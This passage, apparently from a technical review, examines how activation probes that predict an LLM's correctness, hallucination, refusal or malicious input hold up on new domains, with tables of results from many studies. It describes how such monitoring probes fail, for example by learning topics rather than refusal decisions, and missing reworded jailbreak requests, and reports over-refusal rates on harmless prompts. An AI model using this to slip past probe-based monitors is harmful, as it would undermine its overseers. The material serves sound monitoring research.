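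| Method | Drug abuse in clinical notes | Patient mortality | Hate speech | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain training | 0.83 | 0.37 | 0.51 | 0.57 |
| Domain-adversarial | 0.85 | 0.36 | 0.52 | 0.57 |
| Label-conditional domain-adversarial | 0.87 | 0.37 | 0.45 | 0.56 |
| CORAL | 0.85 | 0.40 | 0.49 | 0.58 |
| IRM | 0.85 | 0.40 | 0.51 | 0.59 |
| Group DRO | 0.84 | 0.36 | 0.50 | 0.57 |
| Discarding texts to equalize base rates | 0.87 | 0.47 | 0.61 | 0.65 |

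Equalizing the base rates helped far more than any of the penalties, even though it discarded data. Repeating texts instead did almost as well, averaging 0.64. The base-rate bound can't fully explain the penalties' poor results, because the label-conditional method avoids it and did no better. These tests used whole text classifiers and no new sources. They show how well each method removes a known shortcut, which is only part of what a probe needs on an unfamiliar domain.

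Tan and colleagues also found that the size of the change in base rates explained 86% to 97% of the variation in scores, while scores on data like the training set didn't predict which runs would still do well after the change. A developer can run the same stress test on source data alone by resampling the test questions to raise or lower the model's accuracy in each dataset, then checking how quickly the probe gets worse.

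### SIFT and the faithfulness of written reasoning

The closest test on hidden states is SIFT, a detector by Mohammad and colleagues that combines IRM with domain-adversarial training. SIFT is an answer-side method, and it predicts whether a model's written reasoning really produced its answer, not whether the answer is correct. A small neural network makes this prediction from a summary of how the hidden states change across layers and reasoning steps. The "domains" in the training penalties are mostly altered versions of the same reasoning, such as paraphrases and translations.

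On new kinds of reasoning problems, SIFT's AUROC was 0.71, compared with 0.70 for a logistic regression on averaged final-layer states and 0.72 for a detector based on attention patterns. SIFT's 0.01 lead over the logistic regression is doubtful, because another table in the same paper lists SIFT's average on new domains as 0.63. SIFT had the smallest transfer gap, but partly because it did worse on the domain it was trained on, with 0.75 compared with 0.79 for the logistic regression.

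The researchers compared the alternatives on a combined score, which rewards a detector for keeping its verdict after harmless changes, changing it when the reasoning stops being faithful, and not abstaining too often:

| Method | Combined score |
|---|---|
| Single detector, plain training | 0.67 |
| IRM | 0.68 |
| Domain-adversarial training | 0.69 |
| Group DRO | 0.70 |
| Average of four plainly trained detectors | 0.71 |
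| IRM with domain-adversarial training (SIFT) | 0.72 |
| Average of four IRM detectors | 0.73 |

In a separate experiment that varied one choice at a time, the two penalties together added 0.02 to 0.03, and averaging four training runs added 0.04. Mohammad and colleagues recommend simple averaging over SIFT for most uses. Logistic regression with an L2 penalty has a single best solution, so rerunning it with another random seed gives the same result. A linear probe could instead be averaged over resamples of the training data, as HalluTracer does.

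The best result for the penalties is on transfer between language models. SIFT scored 0.65 on other models after training on four. It scored 0.61 without IRM and 0.62 without domain-adversarial training.

All of these numbers may be unreliable. The paper reports hidden-state results for Claude 3 and GPT-4o, but also says that the method needs internal states that aren't available for such models. Its headline finding, that random seeds cause over 80% of the detectors' instability, is true of only one detector. The reported figures imply 30% for the hidden-state probe.

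### What remains untested for probes

Nobody seems to have published a test of whether domain-adversarial training, CORAL, IRM or Group DRO helps a pre-generation probe predict correctness, hallucination or refusal on a held-out dataset. Answer-side comparisons don't answer this question either. Deng and colleagues compared SpikeScore with two methods designed for new domains, PRISM and the ICR Probe, but neither penalizes traces of the domain.

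Indirect evidence is mixed. *Representation-based Broad Hallucination Detectors Fail to Generalize Out of Distribution* concludes that detectors pick up cues specific to a task or dataset, which is the problem these penalties are meant to solve. But removing such cues helps only if a shared signal remains. Azizian and colleagues found that sparse probes for different tasks used almost entirely different entries of the hidden state, which suggests that the shared signal may be small.

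*The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* used LEACE to erase the difference between true and false from hidden states in one domain at a time, not to erase the difference between domains. New probes trained and tested within any one of the other domains scored about the same as before, but transfer between domains got worse, by amounts that varied from pair to pair. If erasing the difference between domains has similar side effects, a developer who checks only the scores on the source datasets won't see them.

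The missing experiment would take little compute, because every method can use the same stored hidden states. It would train each method on several datasets on which the model's accuracy differs, hold out each dataset in turn, and report a separate AUROC for each held-out dataset. The baselines should include a plain probe trained on the pooled data and one trained with equal base rates. The strength of each penalty would have to be chosen on a source dataset left out of training.

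## What do a few labels or unlabelled texts from the new domain buy?

A few dozen labelled answers from the new domain can improve a probe's probabilities or its threshold. They improve its ranking of questions less, unless the developer combines them with data from other domains. Unlabelled text helps less reliably, because it doesn't show how often the model is right.

Two failures of Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues' trivia probes need different fixes. The probe for Ministral 8B ranked city questions well, so a better threshold could have fixed most of the problem there. The probes ranked GSM8K questions almost at random, so changing the threshold wouldn't help much.

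### Changing the scores but not their order

Recalibration methods adjust the probe's logit, z = w·h + b, or its probability, p. They differ mainly in how much they have to learn from labelled examples:

| Method | Effect | Values to fit |
|---|---|---|
| Temperature scaling | Replaces z with z/T | One |
| Platt scaling | Replaces z with az + c | Two |
| Isotonic regression | Replaces p with a step function of p that never decreases | Many, depending on the data |
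| New threshold | Leaves p alone and moves the cutoff | One |

A score of 0.9 means odds of 9 to 1. Temperature scaling with T = 2 reduces these to 3 to 1, a score of 0.75. It leaves a score of 0.5 unchanged, so it can correct overconfidence but can't lower every score of a probe that predicts success too often. Platt scaling can, because it adds the shift c. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) describes temperature scaling as the special case of Platt scaling with no shift.

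None of this improves the ranking, because a strictly increasing function of the scores leaves AUROC unchanged. *When Accuracy Gaps Fail to Certify* (Afrin and Shihab, 2026) gives a short proof. Isotonic regression is a partial exception because it can map different scores to the same value, and these ties can raise or lower AUROC slightly.

Platt scaling can also change the ranking if the fitted slope a is zero or negative. A negative slope reverses the ranking, which is occasionally useful. The TruthfulQA probe that did worst on HaluEval in *The Confidence Manifold* would score 0.82 if its ranking were reversed, though refitting it on HaluEval worked much better.

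Correcting each domain's scores separately leaves AUROC unchanged within each domain, but it can reorder questions from different domains and so change the pooled AUROC. A single correction for all domains avoids this, but it can't account for a model that is overconfident about law and underconfident about geography. *Cost-Effective Hallucination Detection for LLMs* (2024) therefore calibrates over many overlapping groups of inputs, which requires labels from each group.

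A correction fitted on one domain may not suit the next. *When Models Know When They Do Not Know* (2026) found that Platt and temperature scaling, fitted on validation data, remained reliable on test data from the same distribution. *Beyond Post-Hoc Temperature Scaling* (2026) tested a Mistral 7B model on data from a different distribution and found that temperature scaling only partly corrected its overconfidence. Both papers studied models' own confidence, not probes. Target labels don't guarantee good calibration either, since errors remained after Platt scaling in the medical study.

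### Correcting for a new base rate

If only the base rate has changed, the developer can correct the probabilities by shifting every logit equally, as described earlier. Suppose the model answers 80% of source questions correctly but only 20% of target questions. The odds of a correct answer fall from 4:1 to 1:4, so the developer divides the odds in every prediction by 16. A score of 0.90 becomes 0.36, and only scores originally above 0.94 stay above 0.5.

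This is valid if correctly answered questions have the same score distribution in both domains, and wrongly answered questions do too. A change in difficulty breaks that assumption. Suppose the model gets 90% of easy questions right and 10% of hard ones, and the probe gives them scores of 0.9 and 0.1. If seven eighths of source questions and one eighth of target questions are easy, the model's accuracy is 80% on the source and 20% on the target, the same base rates as before. The probe's original scores are correct in both domains, but dividing the odds by 16 would lower the score for easy questions to 0.36, although the model still gets 90% of them right.

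This failure is quite likely for pre-generation probes, since a model's accuracy often falls because the questions are harder. A developer can check for it by grading a few target answers and comparing their accuracy with the probe's average prediction. In the difficulty example, both are 20%, so no overall shift is needed. Afrin and Shihab prove that a probe's average calibration error is at least as large as the difference between the accuracy and the average prediction. With 50 graded answers and a true accuracy of 20%, the measured accuracy has a standard error of about 6 percentage points, which is small enough to detect a large mismatch. Fitting only the shift c to those labels would handle both cases.

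Some methods try to estimate the new base rate without labels. Expectation-maximization (EM) starts from the source base rate, uses it to correct the target scores, averages them to get a new estimate, and repeats. It relies on the same assumption. In the difficulty example, easy questions make up a smaller share of the target than of the source's wrongly answered questions, so the estimated accuracy would fall toward zero instead of settling at 20%.

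### What sixteen target labels can do

Afrin and Shihab compared these corrections across eight tasks, including math, summarization and code. They didn't use probes. Their scores are probabilities that a language model writes when asked whether a supplied answer is correct. Eight models with 1 to 7 billion parameters judged 40 answers per task. For each pair of tasks, the researchers fitted corrections either on 24 source labels or on 16 target labels, and tested them on 24 other target answers. A negative change in Brier score is an improvement:

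| Correction | Fitted on | Change in Brier score | Transfers made worse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Temperature | One source | −0.147 | 13% |
| Temperature | Seven sources | −0.163 | 17% |
| Platt | One source | −0.052 | 34% |
| Isotonic | One source | −0.078 | 33% |
| Platt, then EM | One source and unlabelled target scores | +0.023 | 49% |
| Temperature | 16 target labels | −0.171 | 9% |
| Platt | 16 target labels | −0.136 | 12% |

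Temperature scaling on 16 target labels did best, but only slightly better than temperature scaling on seven other tasks, which needs no target labels. The EM correction was the only method that made the average worse. It assumes that only the base rate changes, and it did help in a simulation where that was true, so the real tasks evidently differed in other ways.

The largest improvement lowers the average Brier score from 0.414 for the uncorrected scores to 0.243, which is only slightly better than the 0.25 from predicting 0.5 every time. Most of the gain probably came from pulling very overconfident scores toward the middle, so a probe with sensible regularization may improve less.

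Target labels look more useful with four stronger judges, which have 7 to 9 billion parameters. Their Brier score was 0.299 before correction. Platt scaling fitted on 16 target labels improved it by 0.118, while Platt scaling fitted on a source made it 0.018 worse on average.

Better probabilities can still lead to worse decisions. When Afrin and Shihab applied Platt scaling fitted on the other tasks but kept the cutoff at 0.5, the share of accepted answers fell from 74% to 37%, and the decisions got worse by their cost measure. If a developer only wants to send the riskiest tenth of questions to a person, it is simpler to set the cutoff at the tenth percentile of the probe's raw scores on unlabelled target questions.

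The researchers also used target labels to test whether a correction fitted on the source domain had failed. With 1,024 labels, the test detected only 13% of the failures. A developer with a few labels should therefore use them to fit the correction instead.

### Conformal thresholds

Conformal prediction chooses a threshold that comes with a guarantee. Ashok and May use it with probes that predict a model's behavior from its prompt. For a correctness probe, the aim might be to let through at most 10% of the questions that the model would answer wrongly. The threshold then comes from a calibration set that the developer didn't use to train the probe:

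1. Take n calibration questions that the model answered wrongly, and sort their probe scores from lowest to highest.
2. For an error limit of α, compute k = (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up.
3. Set the threshold at the k-th score, and let the model answer a new question only if its score is higher.

With 19 wrongly answered questions and α = 0.10, k is 18, so the threshold is the second-highest score. If the model would also get the new question wrong, that question's score is equally likely to have any rank among the 20. It passes the threshold only if it ranks first or second, which has a probability of 2 in 20, or 10%.

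The argument works only if every ordering of the 20 questions is equally likely, a condition called exchangeability. This holds when all the questions are drawn at random from one domain, but usually fails when the domain changes. Suppose the scores of wrongly answered questions are normally distributed, and 10% of them pass the threshold on the source. If these scores are one standard deviation higher on the target, 39% pass. *Domain-Shift-Aware Conformal Prediction for Large Language Models* (2025) notes that conformal methods often miss their guaranteed rate in this way when the domain shifts.

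Because the threshold above uses only wrongly answered questions, its guarantee still holds if only the base rate changes. But it doesn't limit the share of displayed answers that are wrong, which may be what the developer cares about. Suppose the probe lets through 50% of the questions the model would get right and 10% of those it would get wrong. About 5% of the answers that users see are wrong if the model is right 80% of the time, but 44% are wrong if it is right 20% of the time.

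Calibrating on questions from the target domain restores exchangeability. A guarantee that at most 10% of wrong answers get through requires at least nine wrong answers for calibration, which means grading about 45 answers if the model is right 80% of the time. This guarantee holds only on average over possible calibration sets. With 19 wrong answers, about one calibration set in twelve would give a threshold that lets through more than 20% of the model's wrong answers.

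*Domain-Shift-Aware Conformal Prediction for Large Language Models* proposes giving more weight to the calibration questions that most resemble the target, which requires no target labels. This needs some overlap between the domains. Afrin and Shihab tried a similar reweighting for Platt scaling, but a classifier that used the words of the questions could typically tell source from target perfectly. The weights came out nearly equal, and reweighting changed nothing.

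Reweighting is more promising when the target is a new mixture of familiar domains. *Conformal Prediction Adaptive to Unknown Subpopulation Shifts* (2025) tested this case for hallucination detection. The standard and adaptive methods both roughly reached the desired recall, but the standard method's results varied more. Such variation can matter more than the average, as it did when Azizian and colleagues tested conformal thresholds on left-out datasets.

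### AdaST: combining source probes with a target probe

Improving the ranking means changing the probe's direction. AdaST (Adaptive Signature Transfer), which Li and colleagues published in October 2026, trains one probe per source domain and another on a few target labels, then learns how much weight to give each. All of them read the final generated token, so they are answer-side probes. The procedure is:

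1. Ask each question in its original wording and in two paraphrases. Sample five answers to each version, grade all 15, and store their hidden states.
2. For each question with both right and wrong answers, subtract the mean hidden state of the wrong answers from that of the right ones.
3. Find the few directions along which these differences vary most between questions, using principal component analysis. Fit a logistic regression that uses only those directions.
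4. Repeat the first three steps for every source and for the labelled target questions.
5. Standardize each probe's scores on the target, and combine them as b + w₁ψ₁ + … + w_Sψ_S + w_Tψ_T. Here ψ is a standardized score, S is the number of sources, and T marks the target probe. The weights can't be negative and must add up to one.

The last step uses the target labels to fit the weights, but the target probe was trained on the same labels, so it would look better than it is. Li and colleagues avoid this with cross-fitting. They divide the target questions into three parts, train the target probe on two and score the third, and repeat until every question has a score from a probe that wasn't trained on it. They fit the weights to these scores and then retrain the target probe on all the labelled questions.

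They tested AdaST on five models with about 7 or 8 billion parameters and six question-answering datasets, using each dataset in turn as the target and the other five as sources. With 25 labelled target questions, the average AUROC was 0.810, compared with 0.742 for the target probe alone. With 50, it was 0.817 compared with 0.773. The results on TriviaQA show how the advantage shrinks as labels accumulate:

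| Labelled TriviaQA questions | Target probe alone | AdaST | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 0.795 | 0.838 | 0.043 |
| 50 | 0.804 | 0.842 | 0.038 |
| 100 | 0.823 | 0.843 | 0.020 |
| All | 0.860 | 0.861 | 0.001 |

The pattern was similar when the probes judged individual steps in math solutions and the domains were branches of mathematics. The average gain fell from 0.084 with 25 labelled examples to 0.043 with 50 and 0.026 with 100.

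These gains come from adding source data to target labels, so they don't measure how much the labels improve on source data alone. That improvement may be small, since with few labels AdaST puts most of its weight on the source probes, and its score on TriviaQA rises by only 0.005 between 25 and 100 labelled questions. A plain average of the source probes, with no target labels, might do nearly as well.

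The 25 labelled questions required 375 graded answers. Li and colleagues graded them automatically against reference answers, so the extra grading took little effort, but a developer without reference answers would have much more work. In a separate comparison, adding two paraphrases per question raised the target probe's AUROC from 0.696 to 0.728 and AdaST's from 0.762 to 0.782.

The benefit of source data also depends on the type of probe. Li and colleagues replaced their own probes with SinkProbe, a detector based on attention patterns, which did better than their target probe when both were trained on only 25 labelled questions. Adding SinkProbe detectors from the other datasets raised its average AUROC by only 0.016, to about 0.79. AdaST with the original probes reached 0.81, even though the original target probe was weaker on its own. Attention patterns may carry less information that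 transfers between datasets, or a stronger detector may leave less room for improvement.

Li and colleagues prove that, as the number of labels grows without limit, the error of a simplified linear version of AdaST becomes no higher than that of the target probe alone. This result does not guarantee the same with 25 questions.

The second step wouldn't work unchanged for a pre-generation probe, because right and wrong answers to the same prompt share one hidden state. But the weighting in the last step requires only a score from each probe, so a developer could apply it to ordinary pre-generation probes.

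### When is a fresh probe the better choice?

A probe trained only on target labels can overtake a source probe, whose direction is partly wrong for the target, once it has enough data. The number of labels needed depends heavily on how close the source probe is to the best direction. As a made-up example, suppose the target's hidden states vary equally in 100 directions, and the means of the two classes are one standard deviation apart. A difference-of-means probe trained on n labels, half from each class, then has a cosine of about 1/√(1 + 400/n) with the best direction. It needs about 40 labels to overtake a source probe whose cosine is 0.3, about 130 if that cosine is 0.5, and about 710 if it is 0.8.

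Published results vary just as widely. *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes* (2025) trained probes for Llama 3.3 70B on synthetic conversations to detect high-stakes situations, such as medical emergencies. It then either fine-tuned these probes on labelled examples from the target datasets or trained new ones on those examples alone. Fine-tuning on 32 examples improved the results, and the fine-tuned probes still beat the new ones at 256 examples, so the break-even point was higher. However, stakes are a property of the conversation and probably mean much the same thing in every dataset, while whether a model can answer a question may depend more on the domain.

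A different method needed far fewer labels from the new domain. *Training-free Truthfulness Detection via Sparse MLP Value Vectors* (2025) detects truthfulness with a small selection of the model's internal components instead of a trained linear probe. Choosing the components with 30 labelled target examples generally worked better than choosing them with another dataset's full training set.

In one test, fine-tuning probes on the new domain barely changed their accuracy. *Reasoning Theater* trained probes on MMLU exam questions to read a model's written reasoning and predict which of four options it will choose, whether or not that option is correct. Fine-tuning them on 19 questions from GPQA, a harder science benchmark, raised accuracy from 67.77% to 67.78% for DeepSeek-R1 and from 50.74% to 50.95% for GPT-OSS.

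This is weak evidence against small label sets, because the fine-tuning used a learning rate of 0.00001, which may hardly have changed the probes. In the same researchers' tests on MMLU, probes trained from scratch at that rate were still at chance after 20 passes through a much larger training set. Fine-tuning at a higher rate, or refitting a logistic regression with a penalty for moving away from the source weights, would be a better test.

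Some fresh probes need few labels when their inputs are well chosen. *Role-Break in Attention Heads* (2026) trained an answer-side probe to detect hallucinated words in a vision-language model's output. With 50 labelled tokens per class, the probe reached an AUROC of 0.936, within 0.033 of its score with all the training data. The number of labels needed varies by task, however. *Coverage, Not Difficulty, Sets How Much Synthetic Data an Activation Probe Needs* (2026) measured how many synthetic examples a probe needs to achieve half of its eventual improvement. The concept being detected and the choice of data split explained 42% to 45% of the variation in this number. The language model that wrote the examples, the model being probed and the detail of the prompt explained less than 10%.

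The number of labels in the rarer class also matters. If a model answers 95% of target questions correctly, 100 graded answers contain only about five failures. *Activation Probes Are Reliable With a Handful of Positive Examples* (Tyagi and Heimersheim, 2026) compared keeping all examples of the common class (the negatives) with keeping only as many as there were of the rare class (the positives). With 1 to 10 positives, keeping all the negatives raised AUROC by 0.045 on spam detection and by 0.055 on detecting dishonest answers. With 50 to 150 positives, it made almost no difference. Tyagi and Heimersheim gave the rare class more weight in training, so a developer who copies this method has to correct the probe's probabilities afterwards.

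They also had a language model write extra spam messages based on the real ones. Doubling the number of positives with these messages helped about as much as doubling it with real ones, but multiplying it by 10 or 20 made the probe worse. A developer who generates extra questions for a pre-generation probe still has to run the model on each one and grade the answer.

### Adapting without labels

The simplest way to use unlabelled prompts is to subtract the target's mean hidden state, μ, from every vector. This doesn't change a linear probe's ranking, because w·(h − μ) = w·h − w·μ, which shifts every score by the same amount. It can also make the threshold worse. If the probe's scores are lower on the target because the questions are harder, re-centering removes that difference. Rescaling each entry of the hidden state can change the ranking, but not necessarily for the better.

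Afrin and Shihab prove that no method can guarantee good calibration from labelled source data and unlabelled target data alone. For example, every question in two target domains could look the same to the probe, even though the model is right 25% of the time in one domain and 75% in the other. Without target labels, a developer can't tell which of the two domains they have, so any method has to give the same prediction for both, and that prediction is off by at least 0.25 in one of them.

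Label-free adaptation therefore needs a reason to think the relation between hidden state and label stays the same. *FacLens* (2024) trains a pre-generation probe, which predicts from the hidden state of a question whether the model's answer will be false. It then adapts the probe to another language model without labels for that model, so its "domains" are models, not subjects. The researchers argue that this works because hidden states relate to errors in similar ways across models. Their argument doesn't show that the same is true across subjects.

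Another option is to adapt the language model that supplies the hidden states. In *A Single Direction of Truth*, O'Neill, Chalnev and colleagues (2025) use a separate "observer" model that reads a passage and its continuation. A probe on the observer's hidden state at the final token predicts whether the continuation contradicts the passage or lacks support in it. To adapt the observer to a set of short stories with logical contradictions, they trained it for two passes over 1,000 stories with correct endings, then refitted the probe. The F1 score, which combines precision and recall, rose from 0.75 to 0.89 for Gemma 2 9B, by 0.17 for Gemma 2 2B and by 0.10 for GPT-2 small.

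The method still needs labels, because someone has to know that the 1,000 endings are correct and the researchers refitted the probe on labelled data. They call it unsupervised because it needs no new examples of hallucinations. The result shows that extra training on the target's text can make its errors easier for a probe to detect, but not that a source probe will transfer better.

A developer could try the same approach before generation by training an observer model on questions from the target domain and using it to predict whether another model will answer correctly. Training the answering model as its own observer would be riskier, because this could change its answers and make the existing correctness labels out of date.

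## Do the same recipes work for predicting refusal and abstention?

Nobody seems to have published a test in which a pre-generation probe predicts a model's own refusals on a dataset the probe wasn't trained on. In the closest transfer tests, probes predict whether a prompt is malicious or unanswerable. In several of these tests, a badly placed threshold causes much of the performance loss, as it does for correctness probes.

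### What a refusal label records

The model itself determines whether it refuses a prompt, but whether its answer is correct depends on facts it may lack. Kazei argues that the late hidden state at the last prompt token must contain information about a coming refusal, because the model computes its first word from that state. The state need not contain information about whether an answer will be correct.

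His results for Qwen3-1.7B fit this argument. A probe that predicted whether the model would refuse or answer wrongly had an AUROC of 0.944 and was 7.4 percentage points more accurate than the best text-based classifier. His correctness probe led by only 2.4 points. All 147 refusals were on questions about events after the model's training cutoff, but the refusal probe's lead grew to 9.6 points when he compared only questions about such events.

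The probe may detect only how Qwen's refusals begin, though. Nearly all of them start with "As of my knowledge cutoff", and when Kazei translated the probe's direction into output tokens, the top ten were all forms of "as". Such a probe might miss refusals that begin with "I'm sorry". When Kazei made the model start its reply with its usual refusal opening on questions it had answered wrongly, only about a third of the replies were refusals, so a developer should label the whole reply rather than rely on its opening words.

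Models also abstain for different reasons. *Abstention Direction in Large Language Models* (Itai, Hirako and Yamagiwa, 2026) distinguishes ambiguous questions, missing knowledge and conflicts with human values, and computes a difference-of-means direction for each in Qwen3-4B. Adding one cause's direction to the hidden states also changed how often the model abstained for the other causes, so the directions have something in common. A probe trained on one kind of refusal might therefore partly work on another, but the paper doesn't test the directions as classifiers.

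Their training data came in matched pairs, such as a question about who wrote *Pride and Prejudice* and the same question about an invented novel. Directions computed from 64 such pairs affected abstention more than those computed from separately collected datasets, which also differ in style and topic. Matched pairs might help a probe for the same reason. But a direction that strongly affects a model's behavior doesn't always predict it well, as Campos and colleagues found with code.

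Many studies label the prompt instead of the reply, and the two labels can differ greatly. *Analyzing LLMs' Knowledge Boundary Cognition Across Languages* (Xiao, Chan and colleagues, 2025) used questions with false premises, such as "When did Google release ChatGPT?" The chat version of Qwen2.5-7B handled only 31% of these correctly in English and less than 1% in Lao, so a probe that detected every false premise would predict many abstentions that never happen.

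### Detecting the topic instead of the decision

In most safety datasets, the model refuses harmful requests and answers harmless ones. A probe trained on such data can score well by recognizing harmful topics, or just the words and phrasing that usually go with them.

*False Sense of Security* (Wang, Wei and colleagues, 2025) found this problem in probes that predict whether a prompt is malicious. The probes were at least 98.8% accurate on held-out prompts from their training datasets, but flagged between 0% and 43% of the prompts in HarmBench and AdvBench, two collections of harmful requests not used in training. The researchers also had GPT-4o replace the harmful content of prompts while keeping their structure, turning "How to make a bomb" into "How to make a bread". Probes trained on the originals flagged 63% to 92% of these harmless versions. They also flagged 40% to 80% of the harmless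 prompts in XSTest, which contain alarming words, as in "How to kill a Python process".

The training data needs harmless prompts that the model refuses and harmful ones that it answers, so that the probe can learn the decision to refuse rather than the topic. Even then, a high score on the pooled prompts can come from a shortcut, as it can with datasets that differ in accuracy. If a model refuses 500 of 600 harmful prompts and 100 of 600 harmless ones, a probe that detects only harmfulness has an AUROC of 0.83. Developers should therefore score the probe separately on harmful and harmless prompts.

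Harmless prompts that current models refuse are getting harder to find. In *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models* (2026), each model tested refused between one and seven of XSTest's 250 harmless prompts (0.4% to 2.8%). Refusal rates were still 15% to 45% on FalseReject, a newer set.

Some apparent refusals come from the provider's classifier, not the model. On OR-Bench-Hard, another set of harmless prompts, the classifier blocked 17.4% of requests to Anthropic's Opus 5, and the model itself refused a further 6.2%. A developer who labels both as refusals trains the probe partly to predict the classifier's decisions.

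*Deep Research Agents Brings Deeper Harm* (2025) trained a refusal probe on a suitable mixture of prompts from seven datasets, including ordinary harmless chats, prompts designed to get around refusals, and harmless prompts that models tend to refuse. The labels record what the model did, and 52% of the 5,234 replies were refusals. The probe reached 89% test accuracy, but it reads the state at the end of the model's written reasoning, so it isn't a pre-generation probe. The paper reports no test on a held-out dataset. If refusal rates differed between the seven datasets, the probe could have gained accuracy by recognizing which dataset a prompt came from.

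### Ashok and May's abstention probes

Ashok and May provide the most direct evidence that a probe can predict abstention from the prompt alone. They trained linear probes on Llama 3.1 8B's hidden state at the final input token, after layer 18 of 32. Two of their datasets, KnownUnknown and SelfAware, mix answerable and unanswerable questions. Examples in the prompt showed the model how to reason about a question and then either answer it or decline. The third dataset, WildJailbreak, mixes malicious and harmless requests, and the prompt told the model to refuse the malicious ones. For all three datasets, they labeled each input by what the model actually did.

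The probe makes a prediction only when it is confident enough. Using validation data, Ashok and May chose the lowest threshold above which at least 90% of predictions matched the model's behavior, a variant of conformal prediction. If the probe's confidence falls below the threshold, the model replies as usual. The results on new prompts from the same datasets were:

| Dataset | Share of prompts with a confident prediction | Share of those predictions that were right |
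|---|---|---|
| KnownUnknown | 15% | Over 90% |
| SelfAware | 44% | Over 90% |
| WildJailbreak | 83% | Over 90% |

The probe therefore makes no prediction for 85% of KnownUnknown. The first column also counts predictions that the model will answer, so it doesn't show how many refusals a developer could catch in advance. The high figure for WildJailbreak may only mean that malicious requests are easy to recognize, since the model had instructions to refuse them. A text-based classifier would have helped check this, but the study doesn't include one. The results also may not apply to models that refuse without being told when to.

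Ashok and May did test transfer, but they predicted which answer the model would give after reasoning in writing, using multiple-choice and sentiment datasets. When the probe was confident, the system returned the predicted answer and skipped the reasoning. They trained the probe and set its threshold on all but one of a task's datasets, then tested it on the remaining one. On average, skipping the reasoning in this way cut inference compute by 81% and lowered accuracy by 2.3%.

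When the probe was trained and tested on the same dataset, the saving was 65% and accuracy rose slightly. These averages cover different sets of tasks, so they don't show that transfer increases the saving. A larger saving could also mean that the probe is overconfident on the new dataset. The accuracy figure compares the system's answers with the true ones, so it doesn't show how often the probe predicted the model's behavior correctly. The probe can mispredict the model's answer and still return the true one.

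The abstention probes weren't tested on transfer between datasets, although training on SelfAware and testing on KnownUnknown, or the reverse, would have been straightforward. Kazei didn't test refusal transfer either. Gemma and Qwen refused too few PopQA and TriviaQA questions for this test, but he notes that Llama refused enough.

Ashok and May also tried to predict whether the model would choose a wrong answer, but their probes did little better than chance. They suggest that a probe can't detect errors that the model can't recognize. Correctness probes work on trivia and code, so this is too strong as a general rule. Their questions had only two options, so lucky guesses made the labels noisy, but this can't be the whole explanation. If the model guessed on half the questions and knew the answers to the rest, a probe that could tell the two groups apart would still have an AUROC of 0.83.

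### Refusal features from a sparse autoencoder

A developer can also restrict the probe to inputs that are known to be related to refusal. Yeo, Prakash and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Refusal in Language Models with Sparse Autoencoders*, compared an ordinary probe on the full hidden state with one that reads only a small set of refusal-related features from a sparse autoencoder. They trained both on plainly worded harmful and harmless requests. The test set contained new plain harmful requests and reworded ones that the model had answered. A probe that tracks the model's decision should treat these two groups differently:

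| Model | Probe | Plain requests | Reworded requests | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | Full hidden state | 0.85 | 0.52 | 0.68 |
| | Refusal features | 0.88 | 0.85 | 0.86 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Full hidden state | 0.97 | 0.03 | 0.51 |
| | Refusal features | 0.83 | 0.66 | 0.75 |

For Llama, the ordinary probe classified nearly every request as harmful, including those the model had answered, because it had learned the topic rather than whether the model would refuse. Probes on random features averaged about 0.5, so using fewer inputs doesn't by itself explain the improvement.

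However, the comparison gives the refusal features an advantage. The researchers had chosen them for their connection to refusal, while the training labels recorded whether a request was harmful, not whether the model refused it, so the ordinary probe had no examples of the difference. An ordinary probe trained on the model's actual refusals, including some harmful requests that the model answered, might do much better. The scores also depend on a threshold, so they don't show how well either probe ranks the requests.

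*Do Sparse Autoencoders Generalize?* (Heindrich, Torr et al., 2025) reports that sparse features didn't transfer reliably in a related task, predicting whether questions for Gemma 2 were answerable. On the training dataset, the best single features had an accuracy of about 0.8, compared with 0.9 for an ordinary probe. On other datasets, the accuracy of both varied widely. Combining several features improved the score on the training dataset but didn't beat the best single feature elsewhere. Some features did work well on some of the new datasets, but choosing features by their training score didn't find them.

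### Unanswerable questions from new datasets

*Detecting (Un)answerability in Large Language Models with Linear Directions* (Lavi, Milo and Geva, 2025) has the most useful transfer test for a label close to abstention. Its probes predict whether a passage contains the answer to a question, using the hidden states of Llama 3 8B and Gemma 3 12B at the template tokens just before the reply. The label depends on the question and passage, not on how the model responds.

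One study compared logistic regression with a difference-of-means direction on four datasets. It chose the layer and token position by adding each candidate direction to the hidden states and keeping the one that most increased the probability of the reply "unanswerable". This requires no labels from the target dataset.

On unseen datasets, the share of unanswerable questions detected fell by an average of 30.2% for logistic regression and 7.4% for the difference of means. That comparison overstates the advantage of the difference of means because it ignores answerable questions that a probe wrongly flags. By F1 score averaged over both classes, the difference of means was better by 2 to 12 points on three of the four target datasets and worse by 8 to 12 points on MuSiQue, whose questions require combining several facts. The probes may also differ in the layer they use, since the difference-of-means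 directions came from near the middle of the model and the logistic regression follows an earlier design that uses the last layer.

Most of the remaining loss came from the threshold. When Lavi and colleagues reset it using labelled validation questions from the target, the direction scored only 2.6% lower on average than one computed on the target. On SelfAware, where questions may be unanswerable because they are subjective or philosophical, resetting the threshold raised F1 from 46–57 to 71–79. They don't report results for logistic regression with a new threshold, so it might also have recovered.

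### Adding an instruction before reading the state

David and Fomin (2026), in *Prompted to Discriminate*, tested malicious-input probes on held-out datasets. The researchers, who work for the security company Zenity, used 13 safety datasets and left out one at a time. They added a short instruction after the user's prompt, read the hidden state at its end, and then removed it so that it couldn't affect the reply. The average changes in AUROC, compared with adding nothing, were:

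| Added text | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen3.5 9B | Gemma 4 12B |
|---|---|---|---|
| An unrelated fact | −0.001 | +0.001 | +0.013 |
| Read the message carefully | −0.004 | +0.008 | +0.006 |
| Classify the input as A or B | +0.036 | +0.012 | +0.027 |
| Classify it as malicious or benign | +0.038 | +0.006 | +0.032 |

Asking for a classification helped even when the labels had no meaning. Qwen gained little, probably because its AUROC was already about 0.95. This method works before generation and needs no target data. A developer could try it for refusal by asking whether the model will comply with the request, but these experiments don't show whether that would work.

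The results also suggest that probes fail less completely than Wang and colleagues found. Without any added text, David and Fomin's probe for Llama 3.1 8B had an AUROC of 0.81 on HarmBench, whereas Wang and colleagues' probes for the same model flagged at most 29% of HarmBench prompts. David and Fomin trained on many more datasets and used AUROC, which doesn't depend on a threshold. Either difference could explain much of the contrast.

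### New languages

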